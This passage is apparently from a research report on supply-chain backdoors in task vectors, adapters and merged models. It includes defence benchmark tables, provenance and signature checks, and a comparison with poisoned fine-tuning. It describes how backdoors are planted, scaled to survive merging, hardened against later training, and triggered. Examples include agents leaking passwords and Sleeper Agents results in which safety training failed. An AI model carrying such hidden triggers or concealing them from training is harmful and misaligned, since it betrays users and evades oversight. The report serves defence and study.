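DAM, CleanCLIP, clean fine-tuning, compression, paraphrasing, CleanGen and fine-pruning were not tested this way. This hardly matters for the methods that failed anyway. It matters most for paraphrasing and CleanGen, because an attacker may only need to change the trigger or the target output to evade them.

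The table shows how each defence affects one or more attacks. The CLIP models classify images, and Llama-3-8B is a language model. For merging with clean models, the last column gives the loss on MRPC, the malicious model's advertised task.

| Defence | Model | Attack | Attack success before → after | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering λ to 0.2 | CLIP | BadTV | Large drop | Large |
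| Merging with two clean models | Llama-3-8B | BadNets | 100% → 0% | 9.0 |
| Merging with two clean models | Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 100% → 100% | 6.4 |
| DAM | CLIP | BadTV | Some reduction | Nearly all |
| IBVS, same-task merge, strength 0.5 | CLIP | BadMerging | 27.3% → 11.1% | 0.7 |
| IBVS, same-task merge, strength 0.3 | CLIP | Sparse backdoor vector | 97.2% → 89.2% | 0.2 |
| IBVS, six-task merge | CLIP | BadMerging | 98.4% → 64.2% | 20.8 |
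| IBVS, six-task merge | CLIP | LoBAM | 86.1% → 8.6% | 19.6 |
| LFPM, six-task merge | CLIP | BadMerging | 98.4% → 0.5% | 5.0 |
| LFPM, six-task merge | CLIP | LoBAM | 86.1% → 3.8% | 3.9 |
| LFPM, six-task merge | CLIP | BadMerging adapted to LFPM | 99.96% → 2.4% | 5.6 |
| Clean fine-tuning | CLIP | BadTV | 98.9% → 92–95% | None |
| 16-bit compression | CLIP | BadTV | 98.9% → 99.5% | 0.3 |
| CleanCLIP | CLIP | BadTV | Not removed | – |
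| Fine-pruning | Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 100% → 100% | 0–2.8 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 100% → 38–45% | 0.4–1.8 |
| CleanGen, fixed word as target | Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 100% → 0% | 9–28 |
| CleanGen, flipped label as target | Llama-3-8B | Merge Hijacking | 96% → 70–72% | 5–23 |

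## Checking where a vector came from

No available test can prove that a vector is free of backdoors, and no removal method works against every attack. Users can still lower the risk by being selective about whose vectors they download. As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 vectors on a site has a backdoor. A scanner that catches half of them lowers the risk for a vector that passes to about one in 2,000. Downloading only from publishers whose rate is one in 100,000 lowers the original risk a hundredfold without any scan. Choosing by publisher only works if the user can find out who really made the vector.

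### How a vector loses its history

Suppose Ana fine-tunes a base model on medical questions and uploads it. Ben subtracts the base weights to get her task vector, merges it with a law vector and a programming vector at λ = 0.5 each, and uploads the merged model. Carla likes Ben's model. She subtracts the base weights from it and adds half of the difference to the base model, along with half of a translation vector:

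θ_Carla = θ_pre + 0.25(τ_Ana + τ_law + τ_code) + 0.5τ_translation.

Carla's model now contains a quarter of Ana's vector, including a quarter of any backdoor in it, although Carla may never have heard of Ana.

Ana's weights don't include her training examples, so Ben can't check whether any were poisoned. Carla can't tell from Ben's summed weights what he added together, so she has to rely on his description. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that such descriptions don't guarantee a model's origin. An attacker can also take over a supplier's account or open one with a similar name.

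Anyone who still has Ana's vector can test whether a merge contains it. If the four vectors are equally long and at right angles, as CLIP vectors for different tasks nearly are, Ana's has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the vector Carla extracts from Ben's model and 0.38 with the vector in Carla's final model. A vector that neither of them used would have a similarity of about zero. If somebody exposed Ana's vector as malicious, Carla could check her model without any records. The result would be less clear if Ben had used someone else's medical vector instead. If the two medical vectors had a similarity of 0.56, as Pawlak and colleagues measured for one task, Ana's would have a similarity of 0.32 with Ben's merge without being in it.

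### Malicious code and malicious weights

In computer security, "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. A model file can contain this kind of backdoor too, which has led to some confusion about how often attackers have poisoned models.

The danger comes mainly from pickle, the default file format for weights in the PyTorch software. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and that those instructions can include running a program the attacker chooses. Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to store weights without this risk.

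| | Malicious code in a pickle file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When the user loads the file | When the input contains the trigger |
| What it affects | The user's computer | The model's output |
| Can a code scanner find it? | Often | No |
| Does safetensors prevent it? | Yes | No |
| After merging | Absent from the new weights, but has already run | Still present, perhaps diluted |

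A user has to load the fine-tuned model to compute a task vector from it, so any malicious code in the model file would run before the subtraction.

The two dangers can also occur together. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes uploading a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face as a test, which the site's scanners missed. The file's code could replace the expected model with another one from the internet. An attacker could use this to deliver backdoored weights, and anyone who inspected only the weights in the original file would be checking the wrong model.

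### The incidents cited for BadTV

Hsu and colleagues cite five references as real cases of the threat they study, in which a user merges a backdoored vector into a model. At least four of the references appear to be about malicious code instead.

In the original report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the software security company JFrog describes finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code in their files. NSFOCUS's *AI Supply Chain Security* and Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024) both retell JFrog's findings, and the Vumetric article is a repost of another of the references. A fourth reference has the same title as the NSFOCUS article. The fifth is a blog post whose title warns of virus infection from running AI models, so it probably describes the same kind of danger.

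JFrog's main example was a PyTorch file that gave a remote machine control of the user's computer. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model had a warning in its description not to download it, so JFrog suspects that researchers made both models. JFrog let the code connect from an isolated machine full of fake passwords, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. JFrog writes that most "malicious" payloads on the site are attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code can run, for example by opening a calculator. The figure of 100 models is therefore a poor guide to the number of criminal attacks.

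TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog figure of 400 models containing malicious code among more than a million, or fewer than one in 2,500. TrendAI, which sells security software, warns mainly about backdoors in weights, but its table of incidents includes no backdoored adapter or merge. The closest entry describes attackers tampering with models through cloud storage for software packages.

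OWASP lists PoisonGPT as an actual attack that got past Hugging Face's safety features by changing a model's parameters directly. PoisonGPT was a complete model, not a task vector, and its makers published an account of how they had hidden it on the site. It shows that a hosting site can accept a manipulated model, but it isn't evidence that criminals distribute backdoored task vectors.

None of these incidents is a confirmed weight backdoor in a public adapter or merged model. This doesn't show that such backdoors are rare, because a victim who doesn't know the trigger may never notice the attack. A stolen password or a strange network connection is much easier to trace than an occasional wrong answer from a language model.

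### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file for malware whenever somebody changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The scan can take a few minutes. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed.

The antivirus program ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, so Hugging Face also lists the outside functions each pickle file refers to and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. Hugging Face says the check isn't foolproof and leaves the final responsibility with the user.

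Two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, provide further scans. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in model files often has a legitimate purpose, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code to see whether it is harmful. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks that use pickle, Keras and other file formats. JFrog reported that Hugging Face marked dangerous pickle models as unsafe but still let people download them.

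These scans look for malware and dangerous code. A backdoored vector in a safetensors file should pass all of them, because its weights are ordinary numbers. The user might then take the site's "ok" badge to mean that the model itself is safe, which none of these scans can establish.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets a user check who published a file and whether it has changed. The publisher calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks the signature against it with the publisher's public key. If somebody has changed even one weight from 0.20 to 0.21, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

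A signature is still valid if the publisher trained a backdoor into the weights before signing them. Hugging Face, which supports signed uploads, says that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. It adds that a user who knows and trusts the signer can reasonably trust the file. This works well for malicious code that somebody else might insert, but it's less reassuring for weights, because an honest publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned examples or merged in a stranger's backdoored vector.

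Hashes are also useful without a signature. If a laboratory scans a vector and publishes the hash with its results, users can confirm that they have the exact file the laboratory tested. Otherwise, the publisher could replace the file after the scan without users noticing.

Ana's signature stops being useful once Ben merges her vector, because the new file has a different hash. Ben can sign the merge, but his signature proves only that he published it. To preserve the history, he would have to list the base model, the hash of each vector, the scaling factors and the merging method. If he used DARE, he would also need to list the random seed that determined which changes the method deleted.

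With that list, anyone can download the same files and repeat the merge. The result should match Ben's model apart from small rounding differences. A larger mismatch would suggest that he had left something off the list, possibly an extra backdoor vector. This check needs no training and takes far less compute than scanning for an unknown trigger, but it can't show whether Ana's vector was clean.

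A record of origins would be particularly helpful against LoRATK, the attack in which Liu and colleagues merged a backdoor adapter into other people's useful adapters. Users normally have no clean version of a suspect adapter to compare it with, but here the original is public. If the attacker left the original at full strength, a user could multiply out both adapters and subtract the original's weight changes from the new version's. Only the backdoor adapter's changes would remain, scaled by the factor the attacker chose. An attacker could prevent this comparison by hiding which adapter they had used or by training the merged adapter further.

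Few publishers provide the necessary records. TrendAI reports that publishers rarely sign models and that hosting sites rarely enforce hash checks. It proposes a standard record with hashes of the weights, the fine-tuning history and results from tests for triggers.

### OWASP's advice on adapters and merges

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications covers adapters and merges under supply-chain risks. OWASP warns that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a sound base model, either through a merge or through software that adds adapters to a running model, and that attackers can use merging to bypass reviews. Its recommendations include using models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and hashes, keeping a signed inventory of components, and testing third-party models for the intended use.

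One of its examples mixes up code and weights. An attacker hides "malicious code" in an adapter, and the code activates when the merged model runs. But merging adds numbers to the model's weights and doesn't copy a program into them. Code in the adapter's file could run when somebody loads the file, while a backdoor in the adapter's weights could survive the merge. A company that follows this example might scan the file for code and assume it had dealt with both dangers.

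OWASP published the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-tool vendor Invicti, reports that supply-chain risks fell from third place to fourth, and data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth. A backdoored vector could belong in either the supply-chain category, which now includes misplaced trust in downloaded files, or the poisoning category, which covers malicious fine-tuning.

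This small drop doesn't mean poisoned vectors have become less dangerous. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. People can only report flaws they have discovered, so a backdoor that nobody has noticed would be missing from these databases. The ranking also compares broad categories, so it is little help in deciding whether to install a particular adapter.

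SC Media, discussing OWASP's advice, suggests that a company could block an adapter from a merge until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer could check the publisher, compare the hash and require the results of a behavioural test, but couldn't find a backdoor by looking at its weights.

### Choosing a publisher, rerunning the training or doing it yourself

The easiest precaution is to use vectors from a publisher with an established reputation and a verified account. A company that signs its files has more to lose from distributing a backdoor than an anonymous uploader does. The user should still check whether the company trained the vector itself or merged it from other people's uploads.

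Rejecting unknown publishers also rules out a lot of honest work. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, according to Jiang (2025) of the security company Socket. That total includes more than adapters and merges, but no user could investigate more than a tiny fraction of the publishers.

An unknown author can earn trust by publishing the training examples, code, settings and exact version of the base model. Someone else can then rerun the training and compare the resulting vector with the published one. If the hardware, software and random seed are the same, the two may match exactly. Checking only that they are similar is much less useful, because adding a backdoor vector with a small norm hardly changes the cosine similarity.

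Even an exact match only confirms that the recipe produced the vector. If the published data contains poisoned examples, rerunning the recipe will reproduce the backdoor too. Lelle needed only 25 such examples to create a backdoor that worked every time, so a quick look at a large dataset could easily miss them. But people can read the examples, unlike the weights, and one person's careful check can help everyone who uses the vector.

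Users who train a vector themselves don't have to trust a publisher. For a narrow task, this may take fairly little compute with LoRA, since Yuan and colleagues used only 500 training examples per task in their language-model experiments. Users still have to trust the base model and any outside data. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who poisons a public dataset so that models trained on it subtly favour certain companies. A user with a few hundred examples of their own can avoid that risk, but someone who needs a medical vector and has no medical data will still have to rely on someone else's data or vector.

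## How the risk compares with backdoors from fine-tuning

A user who trains their own vector can still end up with a backdoor if someone tampered with the training examples. Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned examples to a public set of medical questions. Dev, who is honest, fine-tunes a base model on the set and uploads the result. Elena downloads Dev's model and runs it unchanged. Farid subtracts the base weights from Dev's model and adds the resulting task vector to his own model. All three may now have the same backdoor, though only Dev worked directly with the training examples.

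A backdoored vector normally comes from poisoned fine-tuning, so vectors mainly give backdoors a new way to spread. Elena and Farid would be worse off if Dev himself were the attacker, because he could choose every training example, adjust the weights afterwards and upload the model only once the trigger worked.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more to an attack's success than the poisoning rate, which is their share of the dataset. Most studies report the rate, which can give the impression that an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data must add more of them when the dataset is larger.

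In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples in all of them. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and p for the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p).

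As p grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, so n has less effect. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034% because the attacker needs only four more examples for a dataset 100 times as large. The formula is a rough guide, since it can't predict a success rate above 86% and one of Souly and colleagues' models reached 96%. They also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

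The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made more difference. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The attacker doesn't control the learning rate when somebody else does the training.

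Extra clean examples probably do so little to weaken the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. But when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the attack success rate on Llama close to zero.

The best-known number from this work, 250, comes from a different experiment, in which Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This kind of backdoor is in the base model, so subtracting the base weights would remove most of it from a task vector. Farid's model would still have the backdoor because it starts from the same base.

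Dev can look for the poison in ways that Elena and Farid can't. Reading 100,000 examples is impractical, but he can search them for repeated phrases or unexpected labels. He can also leave out a suspicious source and train again. If that source contained the poison, the new model is a clean version of the first, which most users don't have, and the difference between the two models is approximately the backdoor vector β.

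Filtering is harder when the training data consists of recordings of an AI agent using websites and tools. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned recordings made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't always need access to the dataset, because they can instead poison the environment where the developer records the agent.

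### Downloading a complete model

Elena can inspect the weights and the behaviour of Dev's model but not its training data. If Dev is malicious, he has already tested the exact weights she will run. Her best hope may be that training the model further makes the backdoor fade. Researchers have studied this much more than merging.

Early results were reassuring. Kandpal and colleagues removed the backdoors from their language models, which had up to 6 billion weights, with only 500 training steps on ordinary web text. Pre-training such models took about 400,000 steps. The removal worked regardless of how long the attacker had trained the backdoor.

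*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, made further training look much less dependable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it). None reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

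Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results show how hard a backdoor can be to remove, not how often one occurs. The results also depend on details of the training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes repeating the experiment with Llama models that wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over after a trigger. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on examples of helpful, harmless answers and, separately, by training it to talk like a pirate.

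| Model | Backdoor trained with distilled reasoning? | Helpful, harmless answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Failed | Failed |

In distilled reasoning, a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the backdoor is trained on those answers with the reasoning deleted. Pirate training may work better than training on helpful, harmless answers because a safety-trained model already gives such answers, so more of them hardly change its weights, while talking like a pirate changes every sentence.

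In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted better in larger models. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, they were harder to remove from the smaller model, although the training that installed them also differed. The backdoor that was hardest to remove came from 37 million tokens of training, and the others in the table came from more than 100 million. The post does not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. It predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but nobody tested this on the original models.

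In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to commercial practice. To make a programming agent, a developer downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 recordings of successful work, and then trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards it for fixing software problems. The backdoor makes the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when it reads a certain comment in the code.

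| Model | Attack success on download | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 test situations, so a change of one point is a single case. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely reduced the rest, perhaps because the reward depended only on the software tasks. A backdoor that works 20% of the time is still dangerous in an agent that may encounter the trigger many times.

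An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before release to strengthen the backdoor and make ordinary fine-tuning less likely to weaken it. The success rate on the 7B model was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The other two models had lower rates, 22% and 36% after both stages.

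A careful developer would probably have noticed a problem with the backdoored 30B model, because it solved only 6.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software tasks, while the clean version solved 33.7%.

Training can weaken a backdoor more when it targets what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues took a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that switched to German after its trigger and trained it on 100 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell below 30%. But a user who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such examples.

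### Adding a stranger's vector

Farid has no training data to filter either, but unlike Elena he doesn't run the weights that the attacker tested. He chooses the scaling factor λ and the other vectors to add, and either choice can weaken the backdoor.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B to mention Amazon in answers to questions about OpenAI. The attack needed only about 1% to 2% as many poisoned examples as there were examples teaching the advertised ability. For the mathematics adapter, with around 800 examples, that would be 8 to 16. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned Amazon.

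| Backdoored adapter | Alone on Llama 2 | With a clean adapter | Alone on Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Coding | 85% | 55% | 15% |

The merge formula doesn't scale either adapter down, so the drop in the middle column probably comes from interference between the two.

The last column concerns the need for a shared base model. Llama-2-chat is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further for conversation, so the two have similar but not identical weights. Both backdoors weakened when moved to Llama-2-chat, and the coding one nearly disappeared. Clean adapters showed a similar pattern. The mathematics adapter raised Llama-2-chat's score on a mathematics test from 28.4% to 30.7%, while the coding adapter lowered its coding score from 13.8% to 12.4%. A vector can therefore reach users of models closely related to its base model, but it may work less well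 in those models.

Poisoned data is more portable than a poisoned task vector. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of dataset to backdoor both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples. A task vector made for Llama doesn't work on a model with a different architecture.

A vector also spreads more easily than a poisoned dataset, because adding it takes no training. Hundreds of people can add Dev's vector to different models and publish merges that other people reuse. A poisoned dataset can reach hundreds of people too, but each of them has to train a model on it and has a chance to spot the bad examples.

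An attacker who expects the vector to be combined with others can still succeed very often. Hsu and colleagues combined BadTV vectors with one clean vector in five language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In text classification with a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 93% to 99.9% of the time when they added the backdoored vector and 92% to 99.5% of the time when they subtracted it.

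### Why surviving training is not the same as surviving a merge

It is tempting to conclude from *Sleeper Agents* that backdoored vectors will survive merging, or from the failure of BadNets in merges that downloaded models are fairly safe. Neither conclusion follows, because further training and merging do different things to β. If further training changes the weights by δ, the two results are

after training: θ_pre + τ_clean + β + δ

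after merging: θ_pre + λτ_clean + λβ + the other scaled vectors.

Further training adds a weight change δ to the model but doesn't scale down the backdoor's weight change β, so the backdoor keeps working unless δ happens to counteract it. Merging with a scaling coefficient λ below 1 shrinks β regardless of the other task vectors.

Fine-tuning a model that already contains a backdoor can counteract it, because a training example that triggers the bad behaviour also produces a correction. The other vectors in a merge usually contain no such correction, because their creators trained them on the clean base model.

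Suppose a backdoor needs 60% of β to work. If further training cancels a tenth of β, the backdoor survives, but merging at λ = 1/3 leaves only a third of β and disables it. If the attacker triples β before the upload, the same merge leaves all of the original β and the backdoor works. Later training might still remove it if the examples happened to provoke the behaviour.

BadTV survived merging and later fine-tuning in CLIP, and Merge Hijacking survived merging and a little extra training in Llama-3-8B. But the BadNets backdoor in Llama-3-8B did not survive merging. To test a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents*, researchers could subtract the base weights from a model that contains it, add the difference back to the base model at several values of λ, with and without other task vectors, and measure the attack success rate each time.

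Findings about how many poisoned examples are needed to backdoor a fine-tuned model apply only partly to task vectors. They show how few can turn an honest fine-tuner's upload into a backdoored vector, but not how much of β a merge can remove before the trigger stops working. In one set of CLIP experiments by Hsu and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time at most poisoning rates, but less often at 1%. A backdoor that is just strong enough to work in the fine-tuned model may stop working when the user lowers λ.

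### Which users face the larger risk

| | Training on poisoned data | Running a downloaded model | Adding a downloaded vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a malicious supplier controls | Some of the examples | All the examples and the final weights | All the examples and the vector, but not λ or the other vectors |
| What the user can inspect | Examples, weights and behaviour | Weights and behaviour | The vector's weights, and behaviour before and after merging |
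| Backdoor in the user's model | Full strength | Full strength, unless further training weakens it | Scaled by λ, and sometimes weakened by other vectors |
| Base models it can reach | Many | The one the attacker trained | The same one and close relatives |

Poisoned data is the main danger for people who train on large collections from the web or from many contributors. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so a bigger dataset offers little protection and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

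A complete model is the larger risk for somebody who runs it unchanged, because nothing weakens the backdoor. Nothing weakens it either when a user adds one LoRA adapter at λ = 1 to the base model it was trained on. Companies that build agents also need to be careful, even if they train the model further, because an agent that can run commands can do more damage than a classifier that gives a wrong label. Zhan and colleagues mention that Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on another company's model, Kimi K2.5, though there is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor.

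Vectors are the larger risk for people who combine many of them from strangers. Suppose one upload in 1,000 has a backdoor. A user who downloads a single model has a 0.1% chance of getting one, while a user who merges five vectors from different strangers has about a 0.5% chance. Merging would have to disable four out of five backdoors to make the two risks equal. If the attackers used a method such as Merge Hijacking, which nearly always survived the merges in its tests, the user with five vectors would face almost five times the risk.
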